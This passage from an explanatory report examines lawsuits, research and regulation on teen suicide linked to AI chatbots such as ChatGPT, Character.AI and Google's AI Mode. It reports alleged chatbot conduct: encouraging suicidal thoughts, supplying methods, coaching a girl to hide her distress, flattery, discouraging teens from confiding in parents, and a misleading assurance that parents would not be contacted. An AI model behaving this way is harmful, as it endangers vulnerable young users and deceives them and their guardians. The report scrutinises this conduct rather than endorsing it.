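Character.AI and Google asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google stayed in the case because Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, and Google had allegedly given Character.AI access to its cloud infrastructure. The ruling did not confirm any of Garcia's allegations, because at this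 stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it would justify a trial.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families of teenagers, including Setzer's. Moen reports that the settled cases were dismissed in October. Because Setzer's case ended without a trial, no court will decide what part the chatbot played in his death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

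Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them, according to the encyclopaedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

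On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post admitting that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post was about ChatGPT in general, not Adam's conversations. In its answer to the court in November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had shown risk factors for suicide for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

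No court has tested these claims either. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give harmful help in another.

The Raines' suit against OpenAI was still open in November 2026. In February a judge had grouped it with 11 other suits against the company so that one court could handle the questions they share. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge took them over. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

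### The suits of 2026

Most of the people in the first group of cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the eight cases in the original consolidation request. Two of the dead were minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and the others were 23, 26 and 48. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide.

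In October the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, sued OpenAI. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. They say he had no history of mental illness and police found no family or emotional cause. But suicidal people often hide their distress, so the lack of another known cause does not show that the chatbot was responsible. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued at the same time over psychosis from which they are recovering. The lawyers expect all three cases to join the group in San Francisco.

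A suit filed in early November concerns a girl who survived. Her parents, who call her Emma in court papers, allege that she began using AI Mode in Google's search engine on a school laptop at 13. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), written by the family's lawyers, the chatbot told her she had several serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Monitoring software flagged a document she was writing, and her parents intervened in time.

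The school had blocked ChatGPT and the Gemini app, but not Google's search engine. The New Indian Express' *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) reports that Google is reviewing the claims and that the company says AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. Unlike the children who died, Emma can testify about how the replies affected her.

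### What the families have to prove

Most of the suits rest on strict product liability, under which a company must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every copy has it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California courts can also ask whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, which would let OpenAI cite a feature's benefits to other users.

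In a memorandum filed with the request to group the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers list the features they consider defective, including memory for intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, prompts to keep chatting and availability at any hour. Some of these are also the features users value most.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiffs would then have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger, and that a warning would have prevented the harm. The second point could be hard to prove. When researchers showed adults a banner saying that a chatbot might flatter them, it hardly changed the chatbot's influence on them. A warning to parents might work better, since they could stop their child from using the chatbot.

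Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, such as by releasing a model after too little testing. In four of the eight cases in the original request, the plaintiffs also argue negligence per se, which means that breaking a law counts as carelessness in itself.

The companies reply that strict liability covers products and that a chatbot is a service. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI made this argument and added that it did not have the legal duty Garcia claimed. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a software-based service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

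Conway treated Character.AI's app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in it. Under this distinction, a missing age check is a design issue, while a character's opinion about death is an expressed idea. A chatbot's tendency to flatter is harder to classify, because engineers produce it through training but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

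Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. When a teenager has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a court may have to decide whether the company therefore knew about them.

Another possible defence is Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) raises it as an open question. The defence fits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the model generates the replies itself.

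### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American courts have dismissed suits that blamed songs, films and video games for deaths, because the First Amendment protects speech. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' messages deserve the same protection. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the messages are speech "at this stage", because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech.

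Tech Justice Law, which helped represent Garcia, reads the ruling as a decision that the chatbot's output is not protected, but the judge did not go that far. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points to the words "at this stage", which left the companies free to argue the point again. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge's analysis as cursory.

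The settlement ended the case before she or a higher court could return to the question. The same issue is now in dispute in the Florida shooting case, where a victim's widow argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Even a ruling that chatbot output is speech would not settle claims that don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, such as a complaint that a company never checked a child's age.

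### Legal cause and scientific cause

A California jury would usually have to decide whether a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in a particular death. The defect need not be the only cause, which matters because suicide rarely has a single cause. The companies can argue that suicide is a person's own act, which courts have often treated as relieving others of legal responsibility, though with exceptions.

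Scientists ask whether chatbots change how many people die. The answer can differ from the answer to whether a chatbot caused a particular death. Suppose 100 people in a group would die by suicide without chatbots, and chatbots add 10 more deaths. Chatbots would then account for 10 of the 110 deaths, or 9%. Going by these numbers alone, any given death would probably have happened anyway. Chatbots would have to more than double the number of deaths before they were the likelier explanation for any given death.

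Chatbots could also save lives overall while causing some deaths. If they prevented 30 deaths and caused 10, the families of those 10 people would still have a just complaint.

Nagata and colleagues describe how a chatbot might contribute to suicide. In one theory, the desire to die grows when people feel that they don't belong and are a burden to others, and repeated exposure to pain or the idea of death makes them more capable of acting on it. A chatbot could take the place of friends, make a teenager less likely to ask for help, or make suicide seem normal. A study of 35,000 conversations with Replika found replies that normalised self-harm, but researchers have not shown that the whole sequence occurs in real users. The review concludes that the evidence so far "does not point to direct causation". However, nobody has done the studies that could detect causation, so the lack of evidence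 does not show that chatbots are safe.

### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 11.0 suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24 in 2021. The rate among minors alone is lower. If 20 million Americans aged 10 to 24 used a chatbot, and chatbots had no effect on suicide, about 2,200 of these users would still die by suicide every year.

If 30% of these teenagers chat with an AI on any given day, about 660 would have used a chatbot on the day they died. Many would leave a record of their last conversation, and a grieving parent would naturally search it for an explanation. The true number could be higher, because distressed teenagers seem to turn to AI more than others do.

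The known cases amount to a small fraction of these figures, so counting them cannot show that chatbots cause suicide or that they don't. If chatbots raised a yearly total of 2,200 suicides by 5%, 110 more people would die each year, but the increase would barely be visible in national statistics. Chance alone would move the total up or down by more than 47 in about one year out of three, and the suicide rate also changes for many reasons unrelated to chatbots.

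Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the news media, in which severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. Adolescents may be more vulnerable, but news outlets are also more likely to report a child's death than an adult's, and far more likely to report it than a conversation that helped.

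Researchers do not always distinguish allegations from findings. Zuromski and colleagues describe the deaths of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old as documented cases of harm resulting from chatbots. However, only the boys' deaths, their long use of a chatbot beforehand and their families' allegations are documented.

### What a transcript can show about one death

Unlike a death count, a dated chat log can show whether the teenager disclosed suicidal thoughts, who first raised the subject, whether the chatbot suggested other people to talk to, and whether it supplied dangerous information. The case that the chatbot contributed to the death is strong if it supplied information that the teenager used and had not found elsewhere. The case is weaker if the chatbot only missed a hint, because friends and teachers may have missed hints too.

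The order of events also matters. If a user was planning suicide before the first conversation, the chatbot did not give him the idea, although its replies could still have made an attempt more likely or made him less likely to get help. Phone records and school attendance could show whether he began withdrawing from other people before or after he started chatting heavily.

Selective quotation can mislead, just as selective choice of cases can. OpenAI complained that the Raines' lawsuit quoted parts of Adam's chats without enough context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the family's excerpts or the company's count of more than 100 referrals gives the fairer picture. The count is hard to interpret without knowing when the referrals came and what else the same replies contained.

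Sometimes the family has no chat log to quote. Emma's lawyers allege that Google lets ordinary account holders see their full conversations but withholds those of pupils on school accounts, so neither schools nor parents can read them.

With a full log, researchers could run the same conversation through the same model many times and count how often it gives the reply in question. The fault would be systematic if the reply appeared in 90 of 100 runs, and a rare accident if it appeared only once. Researchers could also test whether a safer version available at the time would have answered differently, which bears directly on whether the design was defective. Neither test would show what the teenager would have done after reading a better reply.

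### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI has data that could help with the wider question. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which the company published in October 2025, estimated how many of its more than 800 million weekly users showed signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people, out of 800 million |
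|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

These are estimates of how many users were in distress, not of how many ChatGPT harmed. Most may have been in distress before using it, and some may have felt better afterward. The estimates also cover users of all ages, so they do not show how many were minors.

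As with the detector described earlier, false alarms could make up a large part of figures this small. But the first row leaves out people who only hinted at suicidal thoughts.

The weekly figure also leaves the yearly share uncertain. It could range from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. The company could narrow this range, and report figures for minors separately, without publishing anyone's conversations.

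### The survey of 3,466 teenagers

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study cyberbullying, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harm from chatbots. According to Nagata and colleagues, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% reported that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

It is unclear what "encouraged" meant to the teenagers. The study's abstract describes the same percentages as exposure to self-harm and suicidal messages, which is a weaker claim. A teenager could have been exposed to such a message in dark role-play, or in a clumsy reply that mentioned self-harm only to offer a helpline. Without the conversations, nobody can distinguish these cases from ones in which a chatbot urged a child to self-harm.

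It is also unclear whether the survey's percentages are shares of chatbot users or of all the teenagers surveyed. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports in one place that 47.1% of users had experienced at least one harm, and in another that 47.1% of all the teenagers surveyed had. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, treats the figure as a share of users. If the 14.7% is also a share of users, it amounts to about 8.8% of all teenagers, because 60.2% had used a chatbot.

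Some answers may not have been serious. Among the users, 60.1% said they turned to chatbots for friendship and more than a third for romantic companionship, far higher shares than in other surveys. Boys and 13-year-olds reported most harms at higher rates. So did heterosexual teenagers, which surprised the researchers because LGBT teenagers usually face more risks online.

Younger teenagers may be more exposed, but boys ticking boxes as a joke would produce a similar pattern. Random answers from one user in ten would account for about 5 of the 14.7 percentage points. Joke answers could therefore inflate the result considerably, but would have to be very common to explain all of it.

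By comparison, only 6% of users in the Australian survey reported harmful advice of any kind, a broader category than encouragement of self-harm. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that question wording strongly affects the results.

Teenagers could also underreport encouragement. A teenager who trusts a chatbot may mistake its encouragement for sympathy, as the girl in Clark's test might have done when chatbots praised her plan to isolate herself. Even if only one in ten of the reports describes real encouragement, that would be about 1.5% of users, or a great many teenagers across the country.

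### People who say a chatbot helped

In a national survey, 91.7% of the young Americans who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot considered it helpful (AJMC, 2026). That may partly reflect how agreeable chatbots are, since people rate flattering answers highly even when those answers are bad for them.

Some users credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them, about 3%, reported that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

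These accounts should be weighed in the same way as the lawsuits. They are sincere first-hand evidence, and a patient reply at three in the morning could plausibly help someone through the night. But suicidal crises often pass, and some of the 30 might have recovered without Replika. The survey reached only people who were still alive and still using the app, so it left out those Replika had failed to help. The lawsuits have the opposite bias, because people whom a chatbot has helped have no reason to sue. The students were also adults, and the Replika they used was much simpler than today's chatbots.

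Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, argue that general-purpose chatbots should connect people with support that researchers have tested. They believe refusals and crisis numbers may protect developers while leaving teenagers without the help they need at that moment. They are equally wary of open-ended conversations that imitate therapy. Morris works for Koko, an organisation that offers online mental health support, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

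### Why trials of therapy chatbots do not settle the matter

There is better evidence for chatbots built for therapy. A 2023 meta-analysis of 15 randomised trials, cited by Nagata and colleagues, found that conversational programs reduced depression and distress but did not significantly improve general wellbeing. Many of those programs used scripted replies. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either access to Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies, or a place on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by about half among Therabot users, a much larger drop than in the waiting-list group.

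These results do not apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Therabot's developers trained it on therapeutic conversations written for the purpose, and staff monitored what it told participants. A general-purpose chatbot is trained partly on what users like and discusses any subject for as long as they wish, and no clinician monitors the conversation.

Some of the chatbots that endorsed harmful plans in Clark's test were sold for emotional support, so selling a chatbot for that purpose does not guarantee that it is safe. The trials measured symptoms in a few hundred people, mostly adults, over a few weeks, and were far too small to show an effect on suicide.

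Zuromski and colleagues raise the possibility that even a helpful conversation could do harm if it led a teenager to put off seeing a doctor. In their August 2026 review, they found no prospective studies, which follow people forward in time, of how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk, willingness to seek help or use of treatment. They also found none that examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

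A month later, Nagata and colleagues cited only one longitudinal study of adolescents, the Chinese one on dependence, and it did not measure suicidal thoughts. At the rate used above, researchers following 10,000 young people could expect about one suicide a year. They would have to measure suicidal thoughts, attempts and requests for help, which are much more common.

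## Age checks, teen settings and laws to protect minors

Since 2025, companies have built versions of their chatbots for teenagers, Character.AI has closed its open-ended chats to minors, and lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Asia and Australia have written rules for chatbots. Most of these measures work only if the company knows which users are minors.

### How a company can find out a user's age

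Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth at sign-up. This collects little data, but a 12-year-old can enter a false date.

A document check is harder to fool. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the company's contractor, Persona, may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and compares the selfie with the ID photo when it has both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. But many teenagers have no ID, and any company that handles copies of IDs, even briefly, attracts thieves.

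Software can also estimate age from a face without identifying the person. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such programs on visa photographs in 2024, even good ones were off by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A service can therefore set a threshold such as 25, let in people who look older, and ask everyone else for a document.

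The fourth method is to infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. According to the company's help page, the model also uses the general topics the person discusses. This method requires no uploads, but the company has to analyse every user's habits, including those of adults.

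### Two kinds of error

Age checks can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would leave about 12 million minors with the adult version.

There is no comparable figure for the second mistake, treating adults as minors, although TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of 1.1 billion adults, the teen version would contain 55 million adults and 88 million minors, so more than a third of its users would be adults.

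Age checks can mistake adults for minors or minors for adults, and a company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Which error is worse depends on the consequences. An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version loses some kinds of roleplay until they prove their age, while a 13-year-old in the adult version loses all the protections meant for her. This favours flagging too many people as minors rather than too few. The case is weaker if a mistake locks adults out completely, or if they have no acceptable ID.

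In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media tested whether ChatGPT would detect a child using an adult account. Testers behaved like young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on topics such as middle-school homework and starting puberty. No account moved to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its reply.

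*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks. A seven-day test therefore can't show that the system would never have reacted. Waiting for more than one statement also makes sense, because a novelist might write "I'm 13" in a character's voice. But two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis, and a parent who saw ChatGPT mention the child's age might assume that the teen protections were on.

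### What the teen version is supposed to do

OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety before other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults, and be clear about what they can expect. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, drugs, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

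These principles describe what the company intends. In SAFE-Teen, a system prompt adapted from them greatly reduced failures overall but did not help models respond to indirect signs of suicide risk.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced the teen version on 18 August 2026. OpenAI applies extra settings, instructions and filters to accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, rather than giving them a separate model. By then the principles also stated that the model should not suggest it has feelings for a teenager, claim to be conscious, or take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay.

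### An "unacceptable risk"

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, and again after the launch. In October it rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different prompts about mental health called for a referral to a crisis service or other source of help. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

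| Replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked a question | nearly all | 13% |

The third row fell by only about six prompts, so although ChatGPT reportedly missed more than a quarter of referrals after the launch, it had missed nearly as many before. The drop in questions is more serious, because clinicians expect a good reply to include a question about whether the teenager is in danger, and ChatGPT's replies mostly no longer did.

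The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered some resource in both periods. ChatGPT also offered unneeded crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD. A teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

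Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating, and clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound. But the reading level of its replies to the same mental health prompts had risen from about eighth grade to tenth grade. It also still talked like a friend. When testers said their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch.

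Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused the differences. The group also did not measure how often its raters agreed. OpenAI objects that the tests do not reflect how the safeguards work in practice, and told Fried that its own, larger data show more hotline information reaching under-18s during that period. An increase in the total could come from more users or more conversations about suicide, so it does not show whether ChatGPT gives a hotline when one is needed.

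The rating is a judgement rather than a measured rate of harm. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that reviewers weigh both the severity and the likelihood of each harm, and that good results elsewhere cannot offset a severe harm. Even an "infrequent" severe harm is enough for the worst rating. Products must also recognise at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT fell short of that threshold on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

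That is a defensible standard for a product used by millions of children. But the assessment did not compare ChatGPT with what those children would use instead, so it does not show that they would be safer without it. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews. If this money influenced the rating, it would probably have made it milder.

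### Do alerts reach parents?

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can turn off some features, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about serious danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, software flags signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If the company sees acute distress, it contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. If it cannot reach them, it may contact the police, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*.

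Common Sense Media tested the alerts with more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's. Testers posed as teenagers and spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

In the group's longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two sent after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant subject. No message sent after the launch gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no further alerts as the testers continued.

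Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious one conversation is. OpenAI's explanation was that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The accounts that produced alerts had existed for weeks, which was long enough to fit both explanations. However, some accounts that produced no alerts had also been linked for more than three hours, which counts against OpenAI's explanation. Common Sense Media did not report how many.

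If alerts worked one time in five, a test of 12 accounts would still produce no alerts about 7% of the time. The result is strong evidence that alerts for new accounts are unreliable, but it doesn't prove that they never work. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa mentions a separate test in which two of four linked parents received no warning. To tell the explanations apart, testers could link new accounts, wait a day and then have a single serious conversation on each.

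Even a reliable alert would not reach every family. Teenagers have to agree to link their account to a parent's and can unlink it at any time, though the parent is notified. Consumer Reports notes that a teenager can also open a second account or use ChatGPT without logging in. Other companies are adopting similar systems. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports that Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers' AI chats suggest a risk of suicide.

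### Break reminders and time limits

ChatGPT's break reminders interrupt long sessions to suggest stopping. Common Sense Media's testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts to the teen version and saw only two reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, which take roughly an hour and a half. They saw none in three-hour sessions divided among several chats. ChatGPT seems to have counted the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time in the app.

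OpenAI has published some evidence that the reminders work. In conversations where one appeared, nearly half of the teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report. Some would have stopped anyway, and OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding the reminder from a random share of users and comparing the two groups.

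Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Reminders timed for very long sessions will therefore reach few teenagers, but those few could include the heavy users who need them most. If 1% of 100 million underage users chatted that long, that would be a million people.

A parent can also set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT shuts down on the teenager's account, but testers got round this by changing the device's time zone. Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, are even easier to leave. OpenAI told Fried that it designed them this way because teenagers and education experts had wanted flexibility.

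### Character.AI's ban and the sale of its chats

In October 2025, facing lawsuits from several families, Character.AI went beyond offering a teen version and announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. It limited these chats to two hours a day at first and ended them in late November. Minors could still use other features, such as making stories and videos.

The ban removed the main source of risk on that service for every minor the company identified, but minors could still pose as adults or move to another companion app. The company also kept years of minors' conversations.

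*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license nearly all its assets. The attorneys general of about 40 states objected. They said the company's data came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Dupré reports in a later article that the data include chats, IP addresses, locations and risk scores.

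American bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal information if the sale is consistent with the privacy policy its customers saw. Otherwise, a privacy ombudsman must first advise the court. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company said its policy allowed the transfer, while the states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy official wanted an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

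The first bidder for the app and its data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it, which offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts its bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai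 expects to complete the sales at the end of the month.

Character.AI says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. If the court enforces this, the states will have won much of what they wanted. But the company can exclude only users it knows are minors, so the account of a 14-year-old who registered as 20 would be transferred with those of the adults. In its announcement, the company also does not promise to delete the minors' chats that it keeps.

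The sale also includes the AI models, which would retain anything they learned from a conversation even after it was deleted from the database. Jones argues that the company may have built the models from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company did so.

### What happens to a teenager's secrets

A therapist who goes bankrupt still owes patients confidentiality, whereas a chatbot company's duties depend mainly on its privacy policy and general privacy law. The main American law on children's online data protects only those under 13. A 15-year-old who tells a companion character about an eating disorder may therefore be creating a record that a company can later sell.

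OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' chats by default, as it does on adults' chats, unless the teenager or a parent opts out. Common Sense Media found that a request for deletion affects only future training. Personalised advertising was also on by default when the group created its teenage accounts, although its testers saw no advertisements. The group reports that a new California law will require companies to turn off such advertising and marketing settings for teenagers in the state.

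Safety measures can reduce privacy. To alert a parent, software has to scan the teenager's messages, and a stranger may have to read some of them. At the rates assumed earlier for a suicide detector, seven of every eight alarms would be false. Human reviewers could remove many of these before they reach a parent, but only by reading more private conversations.

Parents have a strong claim to know that their child may be about to die. In Emma's case, monitoring software allowed her parents to intervene in time. Yet some teenagers confide in a chatbot because of what is happening at home. An alert could put a boy whose father beats him in more danger, or reveal that a teenager is gay before they choose to come out. A teenager who expects their parents to be alerted may also tell the chatbot nothing.

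ChatGPT's current rules are a compromise in which parents receive alerts but cannot read the conversations. This protects much of a teenager's privacy, provided the teenager knows about the alerts. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, however, ChatGPT told a teenager that it would not contact the parents, although alerts were on for that account. The reply may have been literally true, because a separate system sends the alerts, but a teenager would have taken it as a promise of secrecy.

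Clinicians usually explain the limits of confidentiality before a young patient confides in them, and a chatbot could do the same when a conversation turns serious. If the danger comes from a parent, a crisis counsellor would be a safer person to alert. Common Sense Media found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. A fast response is therefore possible, at least in a small service, but it leaves less time to check whether the parent is safe to call.

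### What the laws require

Some governments require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI, some require them to block certain content, and some require them to keep minors out.

| Rule | Main requirement for minors | Age check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI, suggest a break every three hours and not produce sexually explicit images | Not required; applies if the operator knows the user is a minor |
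| US GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025 | No AI companions for minors | Required for every account |
| Australia's industry codes, from March 2026 | No sexual, self-harm or similar material from chatbots able to produce it | Required before access to such material |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure that a chatbot is AI; no exploiting of age-related vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm | Not required |
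| China's rules on human-like AI, as drafted in December 2025 | A mode for minors, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Provider must be able to recognise minors |

SB 243 also requires companion services to publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users of any age. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which makes the law easier to enforce than one that relies on a regulator. But its duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so a company may have fewer duties if it never asks. The law's three-hour reminders would also reach very few teenagers if their chatbot use resembles that of ChatGPT's users.

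In 2025 California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that it would amount to a ban. A separate state law, AB 1043, was written to make phone and computer operating systems ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, starting in 2027, and pass an age range to apps. A parent could then enter a child's age once, and the apps would not need an ID. But the system relies on whoever sets up the device telling the truth.

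The GUARD Act, a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would close the gap in SB 243 by requiring companies to verify every user's age instead of just asking for it. Adults would also have to prove their age, even to use a chatbot that helps with tax forms. The bill would make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct from minors or encourages suicide, if the company knew of the risk or recklessly ignored it. Fines would be up to $100,000.

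Australia's codes focus on what a chatbot can produce. A service that reliably blocks sexual and self-harm material for everyone does not have to check ages, which gives companies a reason to make the product safer for all users. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. The approach works less well for emotional dependence, which can develop without any prohibited content. It also needs enforcement, since Australia's regulator found no meaningful age checks at four companion services in 2026.

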